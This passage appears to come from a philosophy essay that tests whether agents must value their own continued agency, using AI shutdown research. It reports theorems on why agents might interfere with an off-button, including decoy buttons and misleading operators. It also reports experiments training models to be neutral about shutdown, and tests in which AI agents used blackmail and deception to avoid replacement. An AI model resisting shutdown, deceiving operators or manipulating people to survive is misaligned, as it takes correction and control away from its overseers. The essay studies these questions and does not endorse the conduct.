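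Thornley's second theorem suggests that such a lack of preference is rare. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, complete, and independent of which other options are available. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, it must prefer any improved version of one option to the other.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. Since it prefers a long life with 3 facts to a long life with 2, it must also prefer a long life with 3 facts to a short life with 3. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short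 life with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it lives, and so, by the first theorem, a reason to interfere with the button.

Thornley's third theorem, which also assumes complete and transitive preferences, implies that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes interfere even though doing so takes time and resources. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day on which it discovers nothing makes no difference to it. It will then give up discovering 50 facts today to avoid being shut down tomorrow, when it can discover 101. The more patient it is, the more it will give up.

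Thornley uses the theorems to search for a design, since an agent is only sure not to interfere with its button if it violates at least one of their conditions. Designers could train it to dislike interfering, but he points out that a capable agent could also build a decoy button, mislead its operators or get another agent to block the button. Designers couldn't tell whether it had learned a general aversion or only an aversion to the tricks that came up in training, or whether the aversion would outweigh an unusually attractive opportunity. Utility indifference violates the condition that rankings don't depend on the other options, and has the problems that Soares and colleagues describe. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness.

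David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat the unpleasant things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. An agent that would rather keep running might likewise shut down on request, because it cares about what people want or takes the request as a sign that carrying on would be dangerous. This objection casts doubt on whether the theorem's conditions will hold for the agents people build, though it doesn't refute the theorem. An agent that cared only about paperclips, however, would have little reason to shut down on request.

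### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. Someone who doesn't mind which of two £10 notes she receives will choose the first if it comes with an extra penny.

An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither and a small improvement to one would not change that. Suppose a school leaver has no preference between training as a nurse and training as a carpenter. A £100 grant for nurses might not make her prefer nursing, although she would rather train as a nurse with the grant than without it. In that case, she does not value the two careers exactly equally, because if she did, the grant would make her prefer nursing. She has a preferential gap between them, so her preferences are incomplete.

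The second theorem applies only to agents without gaps. An agent with a gap between short and long lives could prefer more facts to fewer within each length and have no preference between the lengths.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley calls each possible life of an agent, from its first action to its shutdown, a trajectory. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, divides POST into two conditions. The agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, and it has none between trajectories of different lengths.

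The fact-finder would then prefer a long life with 5 facts to a long life with 4, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one, even between a long life with 5 facts and a short one with none. This gap is much wider than the school leaver's, since a large enough grant would presumably give her a preference, but no number of facts would make the agent prefer a life of one length to a life of the other.

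Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. When the result of each choice is certain, an agent that satisfies POST picks a trajectory length at random and then chooses the best trajectory of that length.

Real choices rarely have certain results, and an agent that picked at random between resisting and accepting shutdown would not be safe. Thornley therefore proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies Neutrality, which says roughly that the agent never gives up anything it values to make one length of life more likely than another. For example, in one prompt that Cullen and colleagues gave to language models, the model has to summarise a legal case for a score out of 10, and it can write a script that changes its chances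 of an early shutdown.

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't write the script | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each time of shutdown. Not writing the script scores 3 instead of 1 if shutdown comes early, and 9 instead of 7 if it comes late. The neutral agent therefore doesn't write it, although it would score more on average if it did.

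This changes the trade-off in the third theorem. A patient agent weighs what it would lose by interfering with the button against the benefit of a longer life. A neutral agent gives that benefit no weight, so even a tiny loss is enough to decide against interfering. Neutrality alone would not rule out interference that involved no loss, but interfering would nearly always use some time or computing power.

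An old objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. The school leaver could swap a nursing place with the grant for a carpentry place, and then swap that for a nursing place without the grant. She had no preference against either swap, yet she ends up £100 worse off. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such traps by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past choices bind an agent in this way, but he argues that engineers only need agents that can do it. Constitutivists can't set the question of rationality aside so easily, because a neutral agent is a counterexample to their claim only if it is coherent.

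### Training agents to be neutral

A system that learns from rewards usually settles on whichever action brings the most reward, so training it to choose randomly between longer and shorter lives requires rewards that make random choice the best policy. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a reward scheme, called DReST. The agent goes through a series of short episodes. In each, its reward is a share of the best score available for the length of life it chose, and the reward shrinks if it has already chosen that length often. Because the agent can't tell which episode it is in, it can't simply alternate between lengths, and it does best by choosing at random. In tests on small grids, simple agents learned both to choose randomly between lengths and to score well at whichever length they chose.

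Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to neural-network agents. These agents move around a grid and collect coins of different values until a time limit shuts them down, and they can delay the shutdown by pressing a button. The researchers trained them for 100 million steps with two standard learning methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids.

They used two measures. The first, which they also call neutrality, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses both equally often. The second, usefulness, is the share of the best possible score for its chosen length that the agent gets on average.

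Agents that learned from an ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality. The DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, about what an agent would score if it chose one length four times out of five. They were also more useful on the new grids, scoring 0.74 with either method, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues call the greater usefulness surprising. The ordinary agents did better only on the grids they had trained on.

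In the first version of their language model experiments, Cullen and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reported that the training made the models about half as likely, on average, to pay to change when they shut down. Qwen's probability of paying dropped to 0.30, from 0.62, and Llama's to 0.23, from 0.42. On 7 October 2026 they announced that some of the language model results had depended partly on the order in which the prompts listed the options. A model that tends to choose the first option can appear to have a preference about shutdown when it has none.

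Cullen and colleagues then repeated the work on four other models, putting the options in random order and letting the models reason briefly before answering. Each of the 2,048 training prompts describes a task and asks the model to choose when it will be shut down and, in most cases, whether to do the task well or badly. In one prompt, an economic analysis could score 5 if shutdown comes after 50,000 steps and 9 if it comes after 100,000. They then tested the models on 500 prompts about kinds of task absent from training. The table gives the neutrality scores.

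| Model | No extra training | Ordinary reward | DReST reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 |

All four DReST models scored at least 0.99 on usefulness, so they almost always chose to do the task well. If a model split its answers the same way on every prompt, a neutrality score of 0.65 would mean choosing one length about five times in six, and 0.88 would mean choosing it about seven times in ten. The training made the models' choices about shutdown far less predictable, but the models still didn't choose each length equally often.

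Their most important test was whether the models would also refuse to give something up for a longer or shorter life, since the training prompts had offered only results that were certain. On 500 prompts like the legal case, the share of answers that gave something up was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, depending on the model. When the expected gain from influencing shutdown was small, it was 17 to 27 points lower. So some of what the models learned did carry over from random choice to Neutrality, but a drop of 5 points is modest. The test also used multiple-choice questions about an imagined shutdown, and a model that answers them neutrally might behave differently if it could really delay its own shutdown.

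### What neutrality costs

The usefulness measure compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time, so a neutral agent can get a high usefulness score and still perform worse than an ordinary one. In the economic analysis, a model that always chose the later shutdown would score 9, while a perfectly neutral model would choose each shutdown time half the time and average 7. Both would get the maximum usefulness score.

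Thorstad illustrates a drawback of neutrality with a game in which an agent collects coins on a grid. The game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a delay button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. If the longer game offered more coins, the neutral agent would lose more, and the loss could grow without limit. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely, just as the agent overlooks that it can make its life longer.

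Cullen and colleagues accept that total score would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They don't use it because an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer lives, and such an agent is liable to resist shutdown. They suggest that companies take the training tasks they would have used anyway, add clear ways for the agent to affect when it shuts down, such as asking for more time, and train with DReST. They hope this would produce agents that are useful when they can't affect the length of their lives, and that won't give anything up to influence it when they can. Neutrality doesn't make an agent less useful when it can't affect how long it runs. Operators who want an agent to run for longer can leave it on, but this doesn't help when only the agent can prevent an accident that would end its operation.

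Thorstad regards the lost performance as a safety tax and doubts that the danger of shutdown resistance justifies it. How often current models resist depends on the circumstances. When Biyani and colleagues repeated some of their tests without giving the models a way to check that a stop request was genuine, the failure rate of Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. Ignoring a request that might be fake is not clearly resistance, though, so the result doesn't settle whether the tax is justified.

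### What a neutral agent values

None of these researchers discusses constitutivism, so applying their designs to it goes beyond what they argue. Suppose a neutral agent that makes paperclips finds two faults in itself. One slows its arm. The other has no effect yet but will destroy its power supply next week, which would shut it down for good. The agent repairs its arm if the improvement is worth the lost time, because a faster arm makes more paperclips however long the agent lasts. It doesn't repair the power supply, because that would only make a longer life more likely and would take time it could spend making paperclips.

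The agent therefore values its agency as a means to its present goal, as claim 1 requires. The design is also consistent with claim 2, since the agent still has to reason well and carry out its plans while it acts. But the agent threatens claim 3, that every agent must value its continued agency, because it plans, uses tools and has a goal it could pursue indefinitely, yet won't give up a single paperclip to avoid permanent shutdown. If paperclips are its only final goal, it also contradicts claim 4, but so would an ordinary paperclip maker that protected itself only as a means to more paperclips.

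A constitutivist could reply that an agent can lack a preference between two things and still value both. The school leaver has no preference between nursing and carpentry, and she may value both highly. But she would give up something to keep either career open, whereas the neutral agent will give up nothing for a longer life. It is hard to see how the agent could value its continued agency if valuing it never affects what the agent does.

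A more promising reply is that the agent is failing by its own standards. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, a longer life is a means to that end, so ignoring it is a mistake. This would be right if the agent did want that, but a neutral agent wants as many paperclips as possible in whatever time it has. It doesn't rank a long life with many paperclips above a short life with few. The constitutivist would have to show that every agent must rank lives of different lengths this way.

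Neutral agents pose a different challenge to constitutivism than shutdown-seeking agents do. A constitutivist can accuse a shutdown-seeking agent of working against itself, but a neutral agent has a goal that gives it plenty to do. Its unusual feature is the gap in its preferences, so a constitutivist who calls it defective has to object to that gap. People have preferential gaps too, although theirs are usually narrower, and few of us would call a school leaver a defective agent because an extra £100 for one option doesn't settle her choice.

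## Gewirth's argument that agents must value their freedom and well-being

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tried to prove that anyone who acts for any purpose must accept that every agent has rights. In the first part of the proof, which concerns the agent alone, he argues that every agent must regard her own freedom and well-being as "necessary goods", whatever else she wants. Since he counts life as part of well-being, a machine that works towards its own shutdown looks like an exception, and so does one that won't give up a single paperclip to keep running.

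### Arguing from the agent's point of view

Facts alone don't seem to establish what anyone should value. People need freedom to act, but it doesn't follow that freedom is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Gewirth gets around this problem by starting from a value judgement that every agent makes by acting for a purpose, then asking what else the agent must accept to be consistent. He calls this the dialectically necessary method. It is dialectical because it works from the agent's own judgements, and necessary because it uses only judgements that no agent can avoid.

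Gewirth claims that a burglar regards their own purpose as good, and so must also regard certain other things as good, but he doesn't claim that the purpose is good. His argument aims to show what every agent must accept, not what is true independently of agents.

Beyleveld, who had defended the argument for some thirty years, holds in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that an agent who rejects a dialectically necessary judgement has misunderstood what it is to be an agent. The method allows no premise that depends on what only some agents want, so a single agent that could understand one of the steps and consistently reject it would refute the argument.

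### From a purpose to necessary goods

The first stage has four steps:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act at all, and to succeed in general, whatever my purpose is.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.

Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a handout for students, goes directly from "E is good", where E is the agent's purpose, to "My freedom and well-being are necessary goods". Step 3 fills that gap, and most of the problems that shutdown-seeking agents pose for the argument occur there.

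The first step is that action is voluntary and has a purpose. The agent controls what she does by her own unforced and informed choice, and she does it to bring something about. Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, adds that she need only feel she is the cause of her behaviour, whether or not she has free will.

In the second step, "good" means only "worth achieving" by whatever standard the agent uses. Someone who eats and drinks too much may know that it will ruin his health and still regard the next meal as good in this sense. For Beyleveld, valuing a purpose is having a positive attitude towards it strong enough to move the agent to act. If a machine has attitudes at all, and it presses its off-button in order to be shut down, then it values shutdown in this sense.

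The third step depends on a principle about means and ends. If an agent thinks she has to do something to achieve her purpose, she should value doing it as much as she values the purpose, or else give the purpose up. Freedom and well-being are supposed to be means to every purpose. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour, without coercion, deception or compulsion. Well-being has three levels:

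- Basic well-being is what an agent needs to act at all, such as life, health and mental equilibrium.
- Nonsubtractive well-being is what she needs to keep her abilities undiminished, such as accurate information and promises she can rely on.
- Additive well-being is what she needs to increase her abilities, such as education and self-esteem.

Beyleveld points out that what basic well-being requires varies with the kind of agent. Human beings need air of a certain composition, but other agents might not. For a machine, basic well-being would presumably include electricity, working hardware and uncorrupted memory, though neither he nor Gewirth gives such a list.

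Gewirth then argues that an agent who says she must have freedom and well-being has to claim rights to them, because otherwise she would be accepting that others may take them away. Her only ground for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes, so she has to grant the same rights to every other agent.

### Agents who want to die

A person who wants to die is the closest human parallel to a shutdown-seeking machine. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, reports that Gewirth thought suicide permissible but insisted that even a suicidal person must value her agency, because she needs it to carry out her plan. Regan largely agrees. Some people who want to die are physically unable to end their lives, and others are stopped, which shows that a suicidal person has reason to value certain abilities and freedom from interference.

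Regan argues that this doesn't extend to life itself. He imagines Joan, who wants to be dead. Joan can value her ability to kill herself without valuing the life on which that ability depends. She can't do anything unless she is alive, but if she weren't alive she would already have what she wants, so she need not value being alive even as a means.

The example exposes a gap in step 3. Wanting an end doesn't commit an agent to valuing every condition of her acting to achieve it, because losing a condition may itself achieve the end. Few purposes can be achieved this way (a burglar who dies gets no jewellery), but shutdown can.

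Regan adds that Joan's commitments depend on exactly what she wants. If she wants to perform the act of killing herself for its own sake, and not just to be dead, she has to value being alive for now, since the dead can't act.

In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth imagines a "prudent amoralist", who cares about her own purposes and makes no moral judgements. Something threatens her life, and she can survive only by taking a certain action. Gewirth says she must accept that she ought to take it, unless she is not even minimally rational or "conatively normal", by which he seems to mean having the ordinary drives of an agent. Joan would deny that she ought to save her life. She need not be irrational, because she has a purpose and chooses effective means to it. Excluding her as abnormal would rely on a premise about what agents usually want, and Gewirth's method forbids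 premises of that kind.

Later in the same essay, Gewirth limits the claim. He writes that the conditions of agency ground an agent's demands so long as "he is an agent and intends to continue to be one". Joan has no such intention, so on this wording the argument doesn't apply to her wish to die, and she makes no mistake.

Beyleveld concludes that an agent must accept that she ought to defend the conditions of her agency unless she is willing to accept general damage to her ability to act. In his view, she can even end her agency without contradicting herself, provided she understands what this does to her ability to act. He also holds that an agent can waive the rights Gewirth derives, so she has no strict duty to others or to herself to stay alive for her own sake. He says Gewirth was wrong to think otherwise about duties to oneself.

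Beyleveld applies this to Dianne Pretty, a British woman with motor neurone disease who wanted her husband to be able to help her die without breaking the law. The European Court of Human Rights found that the right to life doesn't include a right to commit suicide. Beyleveld agrees, because death is not a condition of agency. But he thinks agents have a right to commit suicide as part of their freedom to choose how they live.

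### The four test cases

Gewirth, Beyleveld and Regan don't discuss machines that seek shutdown, so applying the first stage to the four test cases goes beyond what they wrote. The result depends on separating continued existence from the ability to do things, which Gewirth groups together under basic well-being. A machine could be running and able to work, running but disabled, or permanently shut down, and three of the agents discussed earlier would rank these conditions differently.

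| Agent | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Coffee machine that hasn't yet delivered the coffee | Running and able is best, and the other two are equally useless |
| Shutdown-seeking agent that must earn its shutdown | Off is best, then running and able, then running but disabled |
| Shutdown-neutral agent making paperclips | Running and able is better than running but disabled, with no preference between either and being off |

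All three would rather be able than disabled while they are running. Only the coffee machine would rather be running than off.

In the immediate case, the agent can press its off-button now. It needs a working arm and nobody in the way, but only for as long as the press takes. Regan accepts that every agent must care about at least the near future, because actions take time, but here that may be only a second. If a technician unplugged the machine before it reached the button, he would prevent its action but still give it what it wanted, so the machine is in Joan's position. By contrast, a machine must value staying on until it has pressed the button if it has learned to value pressing it for its own sake, or if it has Conitzer's combined goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

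In the earned case, the agent needs more agency and needs it for longer. Suppose it has to translate 1,000 documents before its operators will switch it off, and it has finished 600. The worst outcome for it would be a fault that left it running but unable to translate. It needs operators who keep their promise and accurate information about the languages, both of which Gewirth counts as nonsubtractive well-being. It would also gain from learning to translate faster, which falls under additive well-being. But a power surge that destroyed it for good now would suit it better than translating the other 400.

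In the passive case, the operators will switch the agent off at midnight whatever it does. The agent wants shutdown and needs neither freedom nor well-being to get it. A Gewirthian could say that the argument doesn't apply, because an agent that does nothing isn't acting for a purpose. But Gewirth means the argument to cover prospective agents as well as those now acting, and Beyleveld defines an agent by its capacity to pursue purposes, so an idle machine with that capacity might still count as an agent.

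A better reply is that the operators might forget. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they will, the machine has a reason to remain able to remind them. Regan allows that agents should perhaps value abilities they don't currently need as insurance. But the value of this insurance falls as the operators become more reliable, and it disappears if the machine is certain they will do as they say. A requirement that binds every agent just because it is an agent can't depend on how reliable its operators are.

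In the neutral case, the agent needs its arm and its freedom to make paperclips, so the argument shows that it must value them as means to its task, but not that it must value its survival. Regan, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, describes human purposes with this structure. Someone might want to live in order to give her children a good start in life. She might also want to eat at every three-star restaurant in France, but only if she is alive anyway, without wanting to live longer to do it. Regan calls the restaurant project conditional, and he sees nothing in the idea of agency that guarantees that an agent has any other kind of project.

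The neutral agent is committed to its paperclips in the same conditional way. Unlike Joan, it has no wish for its agency to end, so a Gewirthian can't explain its attitude by making an exception for suicidal agents.

### Necessary for this purpose or for purposes in general

All of this assumes that "necessary" in step 3 means necessary for the agent's current purpose. Gewirth means something broader, because he wants every agent to claim the same goods, and so the same rights, even though agents have very different purposes. He therefore argues that agents must value the conditions for pursuing purposes in general, including purposes they don't have yet.

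Beyleveld defines a generic condition of agency as something whose absence reduces an agent's ability to "pursue or achieve" her purposes, whatever they are. For nearly all purposes, an agent that can't pursue them can't achieve them either, but shutdown is an exception. A machine that sought its own shutdown and has stopped running can't pursue anything, but it has achieved its purpose. So life is a generic condition of acting but not of achieving every purpose, since an agent achieves at least one purpose by losing its life.

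Regan's main objection is that nothing commits an agent to purposes she doesn't have. His example is Zeke, whose only aim is to worship the god Baal. Gewirth wants Zeke to value a freedom that would also let him worship a rival god, Marduk. Regan thinks Gewirth confuses two statements:

- Whatever purposes an agent has, she regards those purposes as good.
- Every agent thinks, "My purposes are good, whatever they are or might be."

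Regan accepts the first statement and rejects the second. Zeke regards worshipping Baal as good because of what it is, not because the purpose is his. He can admit that he would want the freedom to worship Marduk if he followed Marduk, and still think now that nobody should have that freedom.

The same distinction applies to a shutdown-seeking machine. It can agree that if it wanted to make paperclips, it would want to keep running, but this gives it no reason to keep running now. Gewirth treats each agent as a "prospective" agent with purposes still to come, and he quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that people want "to assure forever the way of" their future desires. Regan replies that an agent need care about the future only as far as her present purposes require. Many people do care about purposes they might have later, but he thinks agency itself does not require this.

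Regan still has to ask most people to imagine themselves without any such concern, because someone who achieves one purpose normally goes on to others. An agent whose only purpose is permanent shutdown has no others to go on to. It will need its abilities later only if it fails, and then for another attempt at the same purpose.

### Replies on behalf of the general version

Gewirth and Beyleveld rely most on the reply that freedom can't be divided up by purpose. They call this conceiving freedom in "generic-dispositional" terms. On this view, the ability to choose Baal and the ability to choose Marduk are one ability with two uses, so Zeke can't value one without the other.

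Regan answers that Zeke could give up his ability to choose and lose nothing he cares about. If Baal wants only the right movements at the right times, Zeke would be content for priests to move his body through electrodes in his brain. He might welcome a compulsion to worship Baal, because it would keep him from changing his mind. He would then no longer be an agent, but Regan points out that he might not care. Goldstein and Robinson's machine has a similar reason to resist changes to its goal, and so to welcome a lock that kept it from wanting anything but shutdown.

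The reply has more force for machines in another respect. Planning, memory and tool use are as useful for achieving shutdown as for making paperclips, and a machine that has to work for its shutdown needs nearly all of these abilities. Regan's examples concern the range of abilities an agent needs, but a shutdown-seeking machine differs from other agents mainly in how long it needs them. Even if freedom is indivisible in Gewirth's sense, such a machine can value all of its freedom until it shuts down and none of it afterwards.

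Gewirth also suggests that an agent's general abilities matter more to her well-being as an agent than her particular purposes do, and he gives smoking as an example of a purpose that damages those abilities. Regan objects that training to be a great dancer also prevents people from developing many other abilities, so by the same reasoning they shouldn't dance. People think dancing is worth the sacrifice and smoking isn't, but that is a judgement about dancing and smoking, which not every agent has to share. If agents can sensibly give up some of their abilities for a purpose they value, agency alone can't explain why they shouldn't give up all of them.

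A different defence starts from the fact that agents make mistakes. The philosopher David Cummiskey suggested to Regan that an agent who wants to be guided by reason must admit that she could be wrong about what is worth doing, and so will want to be free to act on better judgements later. Regan replies with the example of another worshipper, Zelda, who would tolerate most gods but finds the worship of Dagon contemptible. Zelda knows that she could be mistaken now, but she could also be mistaken later. She may reasonably think that if she ever came to favour Dagon, this would more probably be an error than a discovery.

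The defence is stronger against shutdown than against Zelda, because shutdown can't be undone. A machine that presses its button today can never find out that it shouldn't have, which seems to give it a reason to wait and think, but only if it can be mistaken about its purpose. If it simply wants shutdown, and holds no view that shutdown is the right thing to want, it has nothing to find out. A machine that did hold such a view would still have to weigh the chance of correcting a mistake against the chance of being talked into one. So the argument from fallibility gives some thick agents a reason to delay shutdown, but it doesn't commit every agent, however confident it is and however long it has already thought about the matter, to valuing its future agency.

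### What is left of the first stage

Beyleveld's later account of the argument avoids most of these difficulties by claiming less. He says most critics accept the first stage and object to the steps from there to rights. But he also says that Gewirthians "do not assume that agents necessarily want to continue to be agents". He distinguishes an agent's judgement that she ought to defend the conditions of her agency from her judgement that she ought to defend them *if* she wishes to be an agent, or a successful one. In his view only the conditional judgement is dialectically necessary.

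A shutdown-seeking machine can accept that judgement. It can agree that a machine that wants to go on acting had better look after its power supply, and then switch itself off. The neutral agent doesn't have to deny the judgement either. So neither kind of machine is a counterexample to the first stage as Beyleveld states it. The first stage supports claim 1, that an agent must value its agency as a means to its present goal, as long as the goal requires the agent to act. It doesn't support claim 3, that every agent must value its continued agency. It also doesn't support claim 4, that every agent must value its agency for its own sake and above its other goals, since Beyleveld says explicitly that an agent need not regard its agency as an end in itself.

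This is weaker than the usual version of the argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth holds that every agent wants to succeed in her actions and therefore can't accept being without freedom and well-being. But an agent whose goal is to be without them can accept that. Readers who took Gewirth to have shown that agents must want to keep their agency were relying on the stronger version, and machines that seek their own shutdown do count against it.

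Beyleveld could still say that a machine that rejected even the conditional judgement was making a mistake. He uses this point against Enoch, who objects that nobody need care about being an agent rather than a shmagent. Beyleveld says that a being that rejects the constitutivists' principle may well be an agent, but one that doesn't understand what being an agent involves, whereas Enoch takes constitutivists to say that it isn't an agent. A counterexample to Beyleveld's version would therefore have to be an agent that understands agency and still rejects the conditional judgement without contradicting itself. Neither shutdown design gives a machine any reason to do that.

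Beyleveld thinks this weak first stage can still support the later ones, because Agnes claims a right to decide what happens to her agency, and she could exercise that right by giving her agency up. Many of his critics doubt the step to rights even when they accept the first stage. Korsgaard's argument aims from the start to prove something stronger, that agents must value themselves.

### Survival behaviour in language models

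Language models that resist replacement might seem to support Gewirth, since they behave as if they valued their agency. The conference abstract on AI survival strategies applies his theory to the tests mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that some AI agents in simulated companies resorted to blackmail and deception. The agents had tools and harmless goals, and they misbehaved both when something threatened those goals and when they faced replacement. The pattern held across 16 models from several developers, and it varied with whether a model inferred that the situation was a test or real. The abstract concludes that the behaviour was a coherent choice of means in response to what seemed to be at stake, rather than random error.

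The abstract combines this with a precautionary argument that Beyleveld developed with Shaun Pattinson. Nobody can directly observe that someone else is an agent. If Albert treats Brenda as a mere thing and she is an agent, he violates her rights, but if he treats a mere thing as an agent, he violates nobody's. So he should treat anything that behaves like an agent as one, if he can. Beyleveld says that Albert has no more basis for inferring agency from Brenda's behaviour than from the same behaviour in an android.

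According to the abstract, two consequences follow. Institutions should protect people's life, well-being and freedom as AI systems gain access to the physical world, for instance through strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. And human safety comes first, so people may shut down or contain a system that threatens it unless a less restrictive measure would be enough. The abstract also says that current systems lack full moral standing, which is hard to reconcile with Beyleveld's reasoning that an apparent agent gets all the rights of an agent. Defending both claims would require showing that language models only partly resemble agents, or that the danger they pose to people justifies treating them differently.

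On Gewirth's account, something is an apparent agent if it seems to choose and pursue purposes, whether or not it tries to survive. A machine that worked through 1,000 translations to earn its shutdown would behave as purposively as one that blackmailed a manager to avoid replacement, and the precautionary argument would apply to both. But since the rights that Beyleveld derives depend on the agent's will, respecting the translating machine's rights would mean letting it shut down. The abstract doesn't discuss this case.

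The test results don't show that agents must value their agency. The author describes the behaviour as a coherent choice of means, which suggests a simpler explanation. If being replaced would frustrate a model's goal, the model has the same reason as the coffee machine to prevent it. Lee, Farmer and colleagues (2025) study a more general version of this effect. They argue that AI agents pursue their ordinary goals differently when running out of resources would force their run to end.

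For example, suppose an agent wants to earn as much money as it can in 100 rounds, and keeps whatever it earns. In each round it can take £1 for certain or toss a coin. Heads pays £3, while tails pays nothing and ends its run. The toss is worth £1.50 on average, but in each of the first 99 rounds the agent takes the £1, because tails would make it lose all its later earnings. In the last round it has no later earnings to lose, so it tosses the coin. This last choice shows that the agent valued the money and protected itself only while it had more to earn, although an observer who saw only the first 99 rounds might think that it valued its survival.

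A model that thinks it is in a test may see no real threat to itself, and so have no need to act. A model could value survival as a means or for its own sake, and either way we would expect its behavior to depend on whether it thinks it is in a test. So this sensitivity doesn't show that valuing survival is inessential to agency either, even though the behavior comes and goes.

Even if every existing system protected itself, this might be because of how companies train them or the text they are trained on, and not because they are agents. There are also many cases in which systems don't protect themselves. In the *ShutdownMod* tests described earlier, models that could check that a stop request was genuine nearly always complied. The claim that all agents protect themselves is therefore already doubtful as a description of agents.

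Gewirthians do not need to defend that description. Beyleveld says that the principle about means and ends is a prescription, and that it would be false as an account of how agents necessarily behave. People often fail to do what their purposes require. How a model behaves is therefore not evidence for or against him, whether it lets its operators switch it off or resorts to blackmail. The claim depends on whether an agent that clearly understands what shutdown involves, and still does not want to avoid it, thereby contradicts any of its commitments. On Beyleveld's reading, the first stage of Gewirth's argument gives no reason to think it does.

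## Korsgaard's argument that agents must value themselves

Gewirth's argument starts from what an agent needs in order to get what she wants, so it barely applies to an agent that wants nothing beyond its own shutdown. Christine Korsgaard starts from what an agent does when she decides. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity. Like Immanuel Kant, she uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to choose ends for reasons. Her argument seems to cover even a machine whose only end is shutdown, because the machine values that end.

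### From having reasons to valuing humanity

An animal that wants food goes and gets it. A person can notice that she wants food and ask whether to act on the desire. Korsgaard thinks this ability to step back creates the need for reasons. Suppose a tired nurse wants to leave before her shift ends. Once she has asked herself whether she should, the strength of the desire doesn't answer the question. She has to decide whether it gives her a reason to go. The argument continues from there:

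1. A reflective agent acts on a desire only if she endorses it as a reason.
2. She endorses or rejects desires in the light of a conception of who she is. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking.
3. She could give up any particular identity, but she needs to have some identity, because without one she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
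4. She has this need because she is a reflective being who acts for reasons, and so because of her humanity.
5. Her particular identities therefore give her reasons only if she treats her humanity as an identity that matters too.
6. So if she values anything, she must value her humanity.

A nurse stays with her patients because she is a nurse, and nurses don't abandon their patients. If she resigned, she would lose that reason. If she also stopped caring about being a friend, a daughter and a neighbour, she would have no basis for accepting or rejecting her desires. So she needs some identity of this kind, and she can ask whether that need matters. Korsgaard thinks she has to say yes, because saying no would undermine every reason she has.

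An agent can value her humanity in this sense and still have a low opinion of herself. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan 2025), the claim concerns the logical form of acting for a purpose, so an agent need not consciously think that she has absolute value. The argument also doesn't yet show that she must value other people's humanity. Korsgaard agrees with critics of Gewirth that consistency can make me admit that your humanity matters to you, but can't make it matter to me. To fill this gap, she argues separately that reasons, like the meanings of words, are essentially shareable.

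Korsgaard writes about human beings, so applying her argument to machines goes beyond what she says. But its premises depend on reflection, not biology, and she allows that alien scientists would face normative problems like ours. The argument would seem to apply to a machine that could ask whether its goals gave it reasons, but not to one that merely searched for effective means.

### Becoming one agent by acting

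In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard asks what makes a movement someone's action. If a craving moves the nurse's legs towards the door while the rest of her protests, it is doubtful that she, rather than something in her, has acted. An action has to come from the agent as a whole, but before she decides, she is pulled in several directions and may not yet be a whole. Korsgaard answers that deliberating and then acting on the result brings the agent's parts together. Whatever else you are doing, in a phrase Erkan quotes, you are "also unifying yourself into a person".

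Even if every action helps to make the agent, an agent that acts in order to stop being one need not be working against itself. As with Ferrero's point about carrying out a suicide, the unity that an action requires need only last as long as the action. A choir has to sing together to perform its farewell concert, but it can sing just as well knowing that it will disband afterwards.

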